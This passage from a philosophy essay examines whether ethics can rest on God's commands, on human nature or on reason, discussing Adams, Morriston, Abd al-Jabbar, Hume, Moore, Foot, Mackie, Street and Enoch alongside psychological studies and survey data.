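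The Ash'arites added that God would never in fact make lying good, because that would be contrary to his wisdom. Their Mu'tazilite opponents could fairly ask what would be unwise about it. If lying has some feature that a wise God would take into account, it has that feature before he commands anything.

Abd al-Jabbar (d. 1025), the leading Mu'tazilite on this subject, held that God's commands only indicate which acts are good or evil, as reason also does. People need revelation to learn how to worship and what happens after death, but a rational person can see without it that injustice and ingratitude are evil. He also argued that if people needed a command to establish any moral truth, they would need a second command to establish the authority of the first, and so on without end. This argument works well against the view that all moral knowledge comes from commands, but less well against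 Adams, who identifies wrongness with being contrary to a loving God's commands and so does not need a further command to make them binding.

Abd al-Jabbar applied words like "just" to God in the same sense as to people. He thought God has the power to act unjustly but never will. Believers who call God just are therefore saying something definite about him. This view made it hard to believe that God had told Abraham to kill his son, and Abd al-Jabbar argued that Abraham had received no such command and had acted on a mistaken assumption.

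Balci (2025), in *God, Ethics, and Evolution*, restates the Mu'tazilite position for a modern debate. He agrees with the critics that commands do not make acts right, but he holds that moral truths still depend on God because they rest on his good nature, and that they cannot change because his nature cannot. He also holds that God is bound by the same basic norms as human beings, so humans can judge him by them.

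Balci describes the limits on God's conduct both as consequences of his nature and as boundaries he has freely chosen. These descriptions are hard to combine, because if his nature fixed the boundaries, it is unclear what he chose. If he did choose them, one can ask what reason he had. It is also unclear why moral truths would need to rest on God's nature if, as Abd al-Jabbar believed, any rational person can recognise them directly.

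### The appeal to God's nature

Many Christian defenders of divine command theory also appeal to God's nature. Like Adams, they derive goodness from likeness to God but still derive duties from God's commands. They argue that because God is necessarily loving by nature, he could never command child sacrifice.

One difficulty is that God is supposed to be all-powerful. Morriston imagines a being who can do everything God can do and can also choose to command the sacrifices. That being would apparently be more powerful than God. Morriston does not think this objection is decisive, because theists can say that God has the best possible combination of qualities instead of the greatest possible power.

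He gives more weight to a new version of Socrates's question. Is God good because he is loving, merciful and just, or are these qualities good because God has them? Most people will probably choose the first answer. It is hard to see why compassion would be any less good if there were no supremely compassionate God. But then these qualities are the standard, which God meets perfectly and a human being might meet imperfectly.

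Koons (2012) argues in *Can God's Goodness Save the Divine Command Theory from Euthyphro?* that the other answer removes every feature that would make God's goodness intelligible. If love is good only because it belongs to God, a believer who is asked what is so good about God can no longer answer that he is loving.

Johnson (2025), in *Whether God Exists Is Irrelevant to Ethics*, similarly argues that even if there were a perfect Form of the Chair, as Plato might have thought, an ordinary chair would be a chair because people can sit on it, not because it resembled the Form. Johnson also argues that God's nature could have been murderous, since nothing outside God determines what it is. This second argument is weaker, because something can be necessary even if nothing outside it makes it so. For example, seven could not have failed to be prime, although nothing outside arithmetic makes it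 prime.

In *Could God Love Cruelty?*, Callahan (2021) defends even the view that God's will settles every moral fact. She thinks there are logical limits on what could count as a system of morality, including that its requirements must be accessible to people in some very weak sense. These limits have the advantage of constraining God's commands without relying on a prior idea of goodness. But they may not rule out Morriston's case, because a morality much like the familiar one but with a single gruesome annual exception does not look illogical, and people could easily learn about the exception.

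### The comparison with the standard metre

The American philosopher William Alston compared God to the standard metre, a metal bar that for many years defined the metre. An object was one metre long if it was the same length as the bar, so nobody could sensibly ask whether the bar itself was really a metre long. Alston suggested that a being is good if its character is like God's, which would make it equally pointless to ask by what standard God is good.

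In *A Critique of the Neo-Platonist Theory of Moral Value*, Büttner and Dolby (2025) find two problems with this. First, someone setting up a standard has to be able to pick it out beforehand. People could point to the metal bar without knowing what a metre was. But the philosopher William Lane Craig says we should choose God's nature as the standard because God is by definition worthy of worship, and only a morally perfect being is worthy of worship. Büttner and Dolby compare this to choosing the bar because it is one metre long. Defenders can avoid this circularity by picking God out through the Bible's descriptions of him as loving, compassionate and so on.

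That solution creates the second problem, because once people have the description, they don't need God to apply it. A draper needs a real bar to measure cloth, but a description is enough to tell people what a griffin is, although none has ever existed. Büttner and Dolby imagine someone who defines a bachelor as a person of the same gender and marital status as Dorian Gray, the hero of Oscar Wilde's novel. A reader who looks him up finds that he is an unmarried man, and can then forget about Dorian Gray. Similarly, someone who has learned from the Bible that God is loving and compassionate can recognise a good person by those qualities whether or not God exists.

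Adams would answer that he is saying what goodness turns out to be, as chemists did for water, rather than defining the word "good". Büttner and Dolby reply that chemists discovered something about the make-up of the water itself. The matching discovery about good people would be that they are loving and compassionate, not that they resemble someone else. Adams could say that all excellences have in common a resemblance to God, which would be a real discovery if true. But this fits some excellences badly. Courage and humility matter because people, unlike God, are vulnerable and limited.

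Craig also says that every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, and that God is a natural stopping point. Büttner and Dolby object that a justification can stop only at a claim, such as that it is good to be loving, and that an atheist can stop at the same claim. They are right about justification, but a theist can still hold that a fact about God grounds the goodness of love, even if people are justified in believing that love is good without knowing that fact. The theist still has to explain why the goodness of love needs any further ground.

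### If God commanded torture

Even if God's nature makes it impossible for him to command torture, some critics think divine command theory still has a problem, because it seems to imply that torture would be obligatory if God commanded it.

What a view implies about a command that could never be given can still be a reason to doubt the view. For example, a butler might believe that he must do whatever his employer orders, but add that his employer is far too kind ever to order a murder. One can believe him about the employer and still think that he is wrong about his duties, because in his view only his employer's character saves him from a duty to commit murder, and the victim's life has nothing to do with it.

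One answer defenders give relies on Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's standard logical theory of statements about what would have happened if things had been different. On that theory, every such statement with an impossible condition is true. If God could not command torture, then "If God commanded torture, torture would be obligatory" is true, but so is "If God commanded torture, torture would be wrong", and neither is informative about torture. Morriston does not find this answer helpful, and he is probably right. It is impossible to find a largest prime number, but it still seems true that mathematicians would be astonished if someone found one, and false that they would be bored.

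Alexander Pruss argued in 2009 that if this kind of objection worked, it would refute every substantive theory of what morality is. A follower of Kant, for example, would have to say what would follow if the moral law required torture. This is a better answer, but it may not protect all theories equally. Someone who thinks torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim can accept that it would not be wrong if it did nothing to anyone, because that change removes what was bad about torture, whereas a command from God would leave all of it in place.

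Philipp Kremers defended divine command theory in 2021 using pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Frederick Choo replied in 2023 that this defence could not save the theory, and in 2024 he proposed his own response, which does not treat the conditional as trivially true.

Adams avoids the problem by holding that only a loving God's commands create duties, so nobody would have a duty to obey a command to sacrifice children. Morriston thinks this is the right result, but he points out that, on Adams's view, if there were no loving God to forbid the sacrifices, performing them would not be wrong either. Adams has to say that it is only contingently true that causing intense and prolonged suffering counts heavily against an act, while Morriston thinks it is necessarily true.

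Adams tries to soften this. He says that people can judge cruelty in other possible worlds from the standpoint of this one, where a loving God disapproves of it. He also thinks readers may be confusing what would follow from a terrible command with what they should do if they seemed to receive one. He thinks Kant was essentially right to say that Abraham should have told the voice he was quite certain he ought not to kill his son, but not at all certain that the voice was God's. Adams also admires the Purka clan, who apparently changed gods when theirs demanded a human sacrifice.

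This is sound advice about voices, but it does not touch Morriston's objection, which is about whether cruelty could have failed to be wrong.

James Rissler goes further than Adams. He believes that God's reasons may be beyond human understanding, so a person who finds it impossible to doubt that God has told him to torture children should obey. Everyone else should try to stop him, since they have received no such command. Morriston asks readers to imagine a man in this position, Abe, who consults his pastor and his whole church. They know that God is good, that his reasons are sometimes mysterious and that Abe is certain of the command, but they all conclude that Abe has lost his mind. Abe has no evidence that they lack, only a belief he can't get rid of, so it is hard to see how he could be justified in acting on it.

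### Why obligation should be special

Defenders can answer the objections about goodness and arbitrariness by claiming that only obligation, not goodness, depends on God's commands. Mark Murphy, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, asks why obligation should then need a command when nothing else in ethics does.

Adams answers that an obligation involves a demand from someone. Murphy agrees that demands can create obligations, but only if they come from someone with authority. To explain authority, he borrows an account from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. When a captain orders a sailor to stay on watch, the sailor gains a reason to stay and also a reason to disregard some of his reasons for leaving, such as being bored. Raz calls this combination a "protected reason". If the captain's order matters because it gives the sailor a protected reason, then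 anything else that gave him one should matter in the same way. Natural law theorists think that basic human goods can give people protected reasons without anyone demanding anything. Murphy sees no point in granting that a person has such a reason but denying that he is obliged.

A defender might say instead that a person has an obligation only if someone is entitled to hold him to account, and that in moral matters this is God. Murphy has several replies. A referee can hold players to rules he didn't write, so God could hold people to account for breaking rules he didn't command. The defender must also explain what entitles God to do this. Greater power and knowledge would make him better at enforcing the rules, but that ability doesn't entitle him to enforce them. And if other rational beings are entitled to hold a person to account, God isn't needed to do so.

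Wielenberg (2022), in *Divine Commands Are Unnecessary for Moral Obligation*, tries to prove the last point from Adams's own premises. In his example, a man ought to leave a bar because of a promise to his wife. His late drinking has badly damaged their marriage. His companions are turning to hard liquor, and he can foresee that if he stays he may well end up taking part in a murder. Adams accepts that the good of the marriage and the horror of murder give the man reasons to leave, whatever God has commanded. These reasons are decisive, and if he stays, he will be guilty and his wife will have a right to blame him. Adams and other defenders of divine command theory use exactly these features to identify obligations. A command from God would give the man more reasons to leave, but Wielenberg doesn't believe that adding to already decisive reasons could turn a non-obligation into an obligation.

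Only a demand is missing, since the man made a promise and nobody ordered him to make or keep it. Wielenberg says Adams gives no support for requiring a literal demand. This is a little unfair, because Adams argued at length that guilt is largely a matter of being estranged from someone. But that argument fits Wielenberg's example well, since the man would be estranged from his wife.

Adams also worried that human demands can be evil, like those of Eichmann's superiors. Murphy's distinction between being entitled to hold someone to account and being able to do so helps answer this worry. Eichmann's victims were entitled to demand that he stop, though they could not make him. Wielenberg does not deny that God could create some duties. For instance, loving one's neighbours with all one's heart might be admirable but optional unless God commanded it. If he and Murphy are right, commands are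 one source of obligation among many, and the lender's right to complain is enough to oblige Kant's borrower to be honest.

### What adults and children think God could change

Much of this argument relies on intuition, and psychologists have tested the intuitions of non-philosophers. In *Immutable morality*, Reinecke and Horne (2018) ran two experiments on whether people think moral facts could be different, focusing on claims that are hard to imagine being false, such as that killing someone just for pleasure is wrong. They give their conclusion in the subtitle, "even God could not change some moral facts".

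*Peoples (inconsistent) attitudes about foundational moral beliefs* (2018), a conference summary by the same researchers, describes a less consistent pattern. Across several studies, people thought it impossible for basic moral wrongs to be right, yet whatever their own religious views, they also maintained that God could change this. The studies concerned the effect of thinking about God's omnipotence, and thinking about an all-powerful being may incline people to say yes to any question about what it could do.

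For *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality*, Reinecke and Solomon (2023) interviewed 129 American children aged 4 to 9 over video calls. Each child heard six short stories in which two characters disagreed. Some disagreements were about widely shared moral beliefs, such as whether it is okay to stomp hard on someone's foot. Others were about controversial moral beliefs, such as whether it is okay to steal food for a hungry person, or about physical facts, such as whether germs are smaller than houses. The child chose a side, then said whether God could make the opposite true and how sure they were. Reinecke and Solomon scored the answers from 1 (very sure that God could not) to 8 (very sure that he could), with a midpoint of 4.5.

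| Kind of claim | Ages 4 to 6 (64 children) | Ages 7 to 9 (65 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared moral belief | God could not change it | God could not change it |
| Controversial moral belief | God could not change it | No clear view either way |
| Physical fact | God could not change it | No clear view either way |

These are average answers, and "no clear view" means the average did not differ reliably from the midpoint. We can learn little about morality in particular from the younger children's answers, because they also denied that God could change physical facts. The older children, however, were significantly more doubtful that God could make it okay to stomp on someone's foot than that he could change a physical fact.

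The children might have answered a slightly different question, whether God *would* do such a thing. Reinecke and Solomon think this unlikely but admit that their design can't rule it out. All the children lived in the United States, and the researchers knew the religion of at least one parent for only about half of them. Earlier studies of older children had broadly similar results, however. Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel found that religious children and teenagers thought stealing would still be wrong if God had commanded it, and a 2018 study found that Hindu and Muslim children did not think gods could change the rule against hitting.

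These results are evidence about how people ordinarily think of right and wrong. They count against any claim that al-Ash'ari's view is common sense, and they are a problem for Adams to the extent that his theory has to fit common beliefs about wrongness. They can't show what makes acts wrong, because widespread beliefs could be mistaken. They also do little to decide between a standard independent of God and one that consists in God's nature. A child who says that God could not make cruelty right agrees with Abd al-Jabbar, who defends the first view, and with Alston and Craig, who defend the second.

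### What would move the dispute

More examples of terrible commands are unlikely to change many minds. Defenders who appeal to God's nature would make more progress if they could explain how God's having compassion makes compassion good. Some of them rely on the old doctrine of divine simplicity, that God is identical with his nature and so has no separate standard to meet. Morriston doubts that it makes sense to identify a person with a set of qualities. If someone could show that it does, Morriston's question of whether God is good because he is compassionate would lose much of its force.

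The argument over commands might depend on duties that no other person seems entitled to enforce. Suppose the last human being on earth is tempted to torture a dog for fun. If doing so would violate an obligation, and not just be horrible, then Wielenberg's appeal to other people's right to complain does not explain that obligation, and a defender of divine commands could offer God's command as the explanation. Critics could still answer, with Murphy, that the dog's pain gives the person a protected reason to leave it alone, and that nothing more is needed.

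Psychologists could also learn more about why people answer as they do. Reinecke and Solomon suggest testing children in more secular countries and asking them to explain their answers. The explanations would show whether a child is thinking about God's character ("God wouldn't do something like that") or about the act itself, as when a child says that stomping on someone's foot just couldn't be right.

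## What each source assumes about reality, and whether duties follow

Each proposed source of ethics depends on an assumption about reality. People who appeal to divine command assume that God exists, since nobody can owe obedience to a God who does not, though most of the arguments over the Euthyphro dilemma would be the same either way. People who appeal to nature assume that it contains standards for how to live. People who appeal to reasoning assume either that there are moral truths for it to find, or that reasoning itself binds whoever does it.

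Even if one of these assumptions is true, a duty may not follow. Kant's borrower plans to get a loan by falsely promising to repay it. He could believe in God, agree that people need to trust each other's promises and admit that his plan is unreasonable, yet still ask why any of this means he must not make the promise.

### A God who gives commands

Philosophers still dispute God's existence because neither side has an argument that convinces the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Religion*, believers have pointed to a universe that might not have existed, signs of purpose in it and the emergence of consciousness. Unbelievers have pointed to the amount of evil in the world, including animal pain, and to the success of the natural sciences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many people do not believe in God, which is hard to explain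 if he wants them to.

The English philosopher Anthony Kenny wrote in 1983 that he could find flaws in every argument he knew for or against God's existence, so he called himself an agnostic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* points out that this might justify Kenny in suspending judgement, but does not settle whether anyone else has good reason to believe or disbelieve.

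A divine command theorist also needs a god who has wishes about what people do. The encyclopedia describes someone who believes that the universe had a designer, but that the designer didn't specifically intend intelligent life to evolve and doesn't care what happens to it. Such a designer might explain why the universe exists, but would give nobody any duties, because he has no wishes about what people do. So even if an argument from the existence of the universe to a designer is sound, a divine command theorist must still show that the designer has such wishes.

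An atheist who accepts that obligations are identical to God's commands must conclude that nobody has any obligations. The same follows if God exists but has never commanded anything. Kant's borrower could reason this way and tell the lender, without contradicting himself, that he has no duty to be honest.

The normative version of the theory includes one obligation, to obey God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this obligation to a rule about army ranks. Privates ought to obey lieutenants, even if a mix-up over promotions leaves the army with no lieutenants to give orders. An atheist can likewise think that any God would deserve obedience. This atheist is not a complete sceptic about morality, but the one requirement they accept never applies to anything they do.

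Hardly anyone will agree that the borrower has no duty to be honest. Most atheists would rather reject divine command theory, and Adams allows for this by saying that if there is no loving God, wrongness is some other property. The concession is sensible, but it means nobody can use Adams's theory to show that morality needs God.

### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of work in philosophy, has twice surveyed professional philosophers about their views, most recently in October and November 2020. It invited 7,685 people to take the 2020 survey, most from philosophy departments in English-speaking countries and the rest from departments elsewhere who publish in English. The survey was completed by 1,785 of them (23%).

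Of the philosophers surveyed, 18.9% accepted or leaned towards theism and 66.9% accepted or leaned towards atheism, while 62.1% favoured moral realism and 26.1% opposed it. Even if all 335 theists were moral realists, they would make up less than a third of the 1,067 moral realists in the survey. So many philosophers think that there are moral truths but do not believe in God.

The survey's respondents had to decide for themselves what "moral realism" meant. About a thousand of them also answered a more detailed question, which gives a better idea of what they took the term to mean.

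| View of morality | Accept or lean towards (%) |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism: moral facts are a kind of natural fact | 31.6 |
| Non-naturalism: moral facts are not natural facts | 26.6 |
| Constructivism | 20.8 |
| Expressivism: moral claims express attitudes | 10.6 |
| Error theory: moral claims purport to report facts, but there are none | 5.3 |

Among survey respondents who took a side, 78% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments might lead people to believe in God, or believers might be more likely to take up the subject, but the survey doesn't show which.

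About 80% of the respondents also placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking universities, so the figures are weak evidence of what philosophers elsewhere think. Nor do they show who is right. But anyone who thinks moral truth obviously requires God has to explain why so many people who have studied the question believe in moral truth but not in God.

### Functions without purposes

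Everyone agrees that nature exists. What people doubt is that it has purposes, or sets standards, that anyone ought to respect.

Biologists talk as if nature had purposes when they say that the heart is for pumping blood. The heart also makes a thumping noise that is useful to doctors, but nobody thinks the heart is for making noise. In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference by defining a part's function as the effect that explains why the part is there. In the past, animals whose hearts pumped a little better tended to live longer and have more young, which inherited their hearts. The noise made no difference to how many young they had. Animals today therefore have hearts because hearts pump blood, although nobody intended them to have hearts.

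This account also explains how a part can malfunction. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, since earlier hearts were passed on because they pumped blood. The failing heart therefore fails to meet a standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

But a biological function does not create a duty to serve it. The human taste for sugar probably has a function, since it would have led people's ancestors to eat ripe fruit, a good source of energy. It does not follow that people today have a duty to eat sweets, or that taking a drug to suppress the craving is wrong. Similarly, biologists can say that the function of the sexual organs is reproduction, which explains why people have them but leaves open how people may use them. Paul VI therefore could not have based his ban on contraception on biology alone.

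He did not try to, since he also appealed to God's design. A believer who accepts evolution can say that God used natural selection for his purposes. This view is consistent, but it makes God's purposes the ones that matter, and people would need some way to find out what they are. Natural selection gave the cuckoo an instinct to lay its eggs in other birds' nests, and few believers would draw a moral lesson from that.

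Biology supports the idea of natural harmony even less. Leopold's wolves kept the deer from stripping the mountain, but protecting trees is not the function of a wolf's teeth. Wolves have sharp teeth because they helped earlier wolves eat, and the benefit to the trees was a side effect. Without the Stoics' belief that providence gives each creature its part in the whole, a defender of natural harmony can still say that people depend on the soil, water and wildlife around them, or that these are worth protecting for their own sake. Either could be a good reason to leave a forest standing, but that reason rests on the forest's usefulness or value, and its order adds no further reason.

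Foot used "function" to mean the part a feature plays in the life of a species now, whatever its history, and said she did not mean it in the evolutionary sense. So natural selection does not refute her theory, but she still needs to explain how facts about the life of a species can determine what one of its members ought to do.

### Hume on "is" and "ought"

The classic statement of that problem is a paragraph in the 1740 volume of Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume describes an odd shift in every system of morality he has read. The author begins by proving that God exists or by making observations about human affairs, writing only about what is or is not the case, and then suddenly writes only about what ought or ought not to be. Hume thinks readers hardly notice the change, though it matters a great deal. "Ought" expresses a new relation, so the author should explain how it can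 be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

Philosophers now usually take Hume to mean that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is, a claim known as the is–ought gap. Some scholars doubt that he meant anything so general, since he based his own account of morality on facts about human feelings. They read him as objecting only to writers who thought they could prove moral conclusions by reason alone.

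Hume's examples cover God as well as human nature. "God forbids false promises" does not imply that the borrower ought not to make one, unless people ought to do what God says. "Human beings need to be able to trust promises" does not imply it either, unless people ought to act as human beings need them to. Each added premise may be reasonable, but it already contains an "ought".

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior found a kind of exception to the rule that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is". From "tea-drinking is common in England", it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid and its conclusion contains an "ought", but that conclusion gives no guidance on how to treat New Zealanders. Defenders of the rule can reply that they meant conclusions that tell people what to do.

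The American philosopher John Searle made a more serious attempt in 1964, using a promise as his example. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." In normal circumstances, anyone who says this has made a promise. Making a promise places a person under an obligation, so Jones is under an obligation and, other things being equal, ought to pay. Searle seems to have started with a fact about what Jones said and ended with what Jones ought to do.

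Critics answered that the step from promising to having an obligation is not a plain fact about language. An anthropologist can report that in some society a man who loses a duel "owes" the winner his daughter, without thinking that he ought to hand her over. Someone who says that Jones really ought to pay has accepted the practice of promising, not just described it. This seems right. Even if Searle's argument worked, it would show only that Kant's borrower ought to repay the loan, whereas Kant condemned making the promise in the first place.

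The gap concerns only what follows logically, so it matters less than people sometimes think. "The glass contains H2O" does not logically imply "the glass contains water", even though water is H2O. Similarly, Adams can say that an act's wrongness consists in God's forbidding it, even though nobody could deduce the wrongness from the prohibition. Someone who bases ethics on nature can say the same about what damages a human good, but they have to support the claim with reasons other than logic.

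### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, tried to rule out that kind of identification too. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks readers to consider any proposed definition of "good", such as "pleasant". If that definition were correct, asking whether a pleasant thing was good would only be asking whether a pleasant thing was pleasant. But people can sensibly wonder whether some pleasures, such as watching an enemy suffer, are good. The question is open, as Moore put it, unlike "Are bachelors unmarried?"

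Moore thought that any definition of "good" in other terms would leave open whether the thing it described was good. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher of evolution, sometimes wrote as if "more evolved" meant "better", but one can still ask whether a more evolved way of behaving is better than what it replaced. One can also ask whether it is good to do what God wills. Moore concluded that goodness is a simple, indefinable property that is not part of the natural world.

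The usual reply is that the argument proves something only about the meanings of words. Goodness could still turn out to be pleasure, or what human beings need, just as water turned out to be H2O. The naturalist realists in the PhilPapers survey can accept that Moore's question is open and still reject his conclusion.

This reply is correct, but chemists could also explain why something made of H2O would boil, freeze and dissolve salt as water does, besides identifying water with H2O. A naturalist about ethics has to explain why a natural property would do what goodness does, including giving people a reason to act. Many people who are not convinced by Moore's argument still feel that a natural fact does not, by itself, give them such a reason.

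### Foot, Finnis and the rational wolf

Foot argued that a description of a species already contains a standard for evaluating its members. Saying that owls see well in the dark implies that an owl that can't is defective. On this view, Hume was mistaken to look for the point at which "ought" enters, because evaluation is not a separate step that follows description.

John McDowell tested this idea in "Two Sorts of Naturalism", published in a 1995 collection of essays in Foot's honour. He imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Wolves hunt in packs, and a wolf that eats the prey without joining the hunt is, in Foot's terms, defective. An ordinary wolf joins in, but the rational wolf can feel the same urge, stop and ask why he should act on it. He might consider lying in the shade while the others hunt, then taking his share.

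It is no use telling the wolf that wolves need to hunt together, because he already knows that. He may agree that the pack would starve if every wolf stayed behind, but he wants to know what *he* should do. Warning him that the others will drive him out gives him a reason to hunt only as long as they are watching. Similarly, the borrower can accept everything Foot says about why human beings need promises and still see that he needs the money.

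McDowell thought that once an animal can reason, facts about what its species needs no longer settle what it should do. In his view, human beings acquire a "second nature" through their upbringing, and someone brought up well can see that a false promise is out of the question without needing an argument from zoology. He doubted that any argument would persuade a person who had not learned to see things this way.

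Foot's best answer is that a wolf with reason has a new way of life, and that living well now includes acting on good reasons. She did hold that acting on reasons well is part of being a good human being, so a borrower who ignores the lender's claim has a defect in his reasoning as well as in his character. If that is right, he can't sensibly grant that he has most reason to be honest and then ask why he should be. But the answer works only if the lender's claim is a good reason, and facts about the species don't show that it is. The wolf could consider the pack's needs and conclude that they give him no reason. Foot then has to rely on a view about which reasons are good.

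Finnis avoids Hume's problem by starting with an "ought", or something close to one. His first premises, which he thinks people grasp directly, are already about what is good, so he doesn't have to derive what people ought to do from facts alone. He also thinks friendship and the other basic goods are good for human beings because of the kind of creature humans are. Human nature would then help explain why friendship is good, although nobody has to study human nature to know that it is.

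Finnis's view requires that there are truths about what is good and that people can recognise them without proof. Many philosophers who say nothing about human nature assume the same, and they face the same difficulties.

### Mackie: would objective values be too strange?

Mackie denied that there are any objective values, and thought morality's power to give reasons would make sense only if there were a God. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that objective values would have to be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". A stone can be heavy without giving anyone a reason to act, but if a borrower's false promise to repay is objectively wrong, its wrongness counts against making it, whatever the borrower wants. People would also need a special faculty to detect this wrongness, since they can't see or measure it. Mackie was also puzzled by how wrongness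 would be connected to ordinary facts. When people say the promise is wrong because it deceives the lender, he asked what in the world this "because" stands for.

Mackie concluded that people who make moral claims are trying to describe something that isn't there. Later, in 1982, he granted that if there were objective values, they would be some evidence for a god who had created them. *Is Ethics Possible Without God?* (2025), a paper in Sterba's collection, quotes that passage but argues that morality does bind people, so something beyond the physical world must make it binding. This could be like Plato's Form of the Good and need not be a person who gives commands. Someone who shares Mackie's doubts will want to know why the Form of the Good is any less strange than the values it would explain.

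Mackie thought his opponents' best reply was to look for "companions in guilt", other things that are just as strange as moral reasons but that everyone accepts. The most promising companions are reasons for belief. A smoker who reads overwhelming evidence that smoking causes cancer ought to believe that it does. Like a moral "ought", this one applies to him whatever he wants, and nobody can see or measure it. If Mackie's argument rules out moral reasons, it seems to rule out reasons for belief as well, and then nobody has any reason to believe his conclusion.

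This is a strong reply, because few people are willing to deny that there are reasons for belief. A follower of Mackie might say that the smoker "ought" to believe it only in the sense that the evidence makes it probable. But the follower would then have to admit that someone who saw that Mackie's conclusion was probable, and rejected it anyway, would not be ignoring any reason.

### Street: could people know such values?

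Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that if there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, people have no good grounds for thinking they know them. She starts from the claim that evolution has hugely influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and repay those who help them, and ancestors with these attitudes would have left more descendants than those without them. A realist has to explain how this influence is related to the truth about value, and Street thinks both possible answers are bad.

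If the two are unrelated, evolution has pushed people's values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might get there, but only by luck.

The realist might say instead that evolution favoured people who could recognise moral truths, as it favoured people with good eyesight. Street replies that there is a better scientific explanation. Parents who cared for their children had more children who survived, and would have done so whether or not parents really ought to care for their children. Morton argues in *Can Theists Avoid Epistemological Objections to Moral (and Normative) Realism?* that believing there is a tiger nearby is usually useful only if there is one, whereas believing that one ought to take care of one's children helps to pass on one's genes even if the belief is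 false.

Street's argument is awkward for Finnis, since life and friendship are the sort of things that evolution would have made people value. It is not a problem for her own view that values depend on the creatures who have them, because on that view there is no independent truth that people would need luck to find.

According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), critics commonly answer Street with companions in guilt too, saying that her argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies differently. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then evolution, by making people think so, has led them towards the truth without aiming at it. If pleasure is not usually good and pain is not usually bad, people are so badly wrong about value that a realist should simply accept scepticism.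 Either way, learning about evolution gives the realist nothing new to worry about.

This reply does not assume that pain is bad, which would be unfair when Street is asking how anyone could know that. But it gives people no way to know which of the two cases they are in. Even if pain is bad, much more argument is needed to show that it is wrong to make a false promise that may never hurt anyone. Still, most people are surer that pain is bad than they are of any premise in Street's argument.

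Believers in God have their own reply to Street, which is that God could have set evolution up, or adjusted it along the way, so that it produced people with true moral beliefs. Many philosophers on both sides consider this reply obvious, but Morton shows a difficulty with it. To explain why God would do this, believers usually say that a morally perfect being wants his creatures to be good, and that they can't be good without moral knowledge. Those are moral claims, which Street's argument is meant to cast doubt on. Morton thinks believers can avoid this problem by showing that God would have enough non-moral reason to give people moral knowledge. If that works, God could help explain how people know right from wrong, even if his commands don't make anything right or wrong.

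### Enoch: why be an agent?

Korsgaard and others who ground morality in agency need only agents, who certainly exist, and some standard that comes with being one. They do not need moral facts outside human beings. Trying to win, for example, is part of playing chess, so a person who moves the pieces without trying to checkmate is not really playing. If acting had an aim or standard of this kind, and morality followed from it, nobody could act without being subject to morality.

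The Israeli philosopher David Enoch made the best-known objection in 2006. He imagines someone who is told that she is not really an agent unless she accepts the standard. She replies that she is happy to be a "shmagent", who is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever makes the standard apply, and asks why she should be an agent instead. Similarly, a chess player bored with checkmate can take up "shmess", which has the same pieces but a different aim. If that player needs a reason to go back to chess, the shmagent needs a reason to be an agent, and the nature of agency can't provide it.

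One answer is that people have no choice about being agents. Even refusing to be an agent is something a person does for a reason, so the shmagent is acting as an agent when she asks her question, though she says she isn't one. Enoch doesn't think this helps. He compares an agent to a prisoner who is forced to play chess every day but may have no reason to care whether he wins.

Hille Paakkunainen has a better answer in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*. The nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has any reason to be an agent. Similarly, a thirsty man has a reason to drink whether or not there is any reason to be the kind of creature that gets thirsty. If this is correct, defenders of agency don't have to answer the shmagent's question. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also concludes that philosophers have greatly overestimated the force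 of Enoch's objection, because both sides have misunderstood where agency's standard gets its authority.

*Is Ethics Possible Without God?* raises a plainer version of Enoch's question. It grants for the sake of argument that favouring oneself over others for no reason is irrational, then asks why anyone should care about being rational. The paper argues that, on a Darwinian view, reason is a tool for surviving and reproducing, like a bat's echolocation, so it would be foolish to sacrifice one's interests to it. But the origin of an ability does not settle what it is good for. People did not evolve to prove theorems about prime numbers, yet the proofs are still valid. Anyone who asks why they should listen to reason is also asking for a reason, which they presumably intend to take seriously.

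The borrower is an agent, so if Paakkunainen is right, the nature of agency may give him reasons whatever he wants. It is less clear that these include a reason to be honest. That depends on Korsgaard's claim that someone who values his own humanity must also value other people's, which is much more doubtful than anything Enoch attacks.

The table lists what each proposal assumes, the main doubt about it and the best reply.

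| Source | What it assumes | Main doubt | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| God's commands | A loving God exists and has told people what to do | Neither side can settle whether God exists, and without him there would be no obligations | Adams allows that without a loving God, wrongness would be some other property |
| Human nature | Facts about a species set standards for its members | A rational wolf can accept the facts and ask why it should hunt | For a creature with reason, living well includes acting on good reasons |
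| Natural harmony | The natural world has an order that people ought to keep | Natural selection does not aim at harmony | People depend on the living world, and it may be valuable in itself |
| Reasoning that discovers moral truths | Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and people can know them | Such truths would be very strange, and evolution could have misled people about them | Reasons for belief are just as strange, and if pain is bad, evolution has led people to a truth |
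| Reasoning grounded in agency | Anyone who acts is subject to a standard that leads to morality | A shmagent can ask why she should be an agent | Agents can have reasons to act without having a reason to be agents |

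## Conflicts between religious codes

People can agree that a loving God has told them how to live and still disagree about what he said. Rabbis, Catholic bishops and Muslim jurists have studied this question for centuries and teach different things about pregnancy, marriage, alcohol and unbelief.

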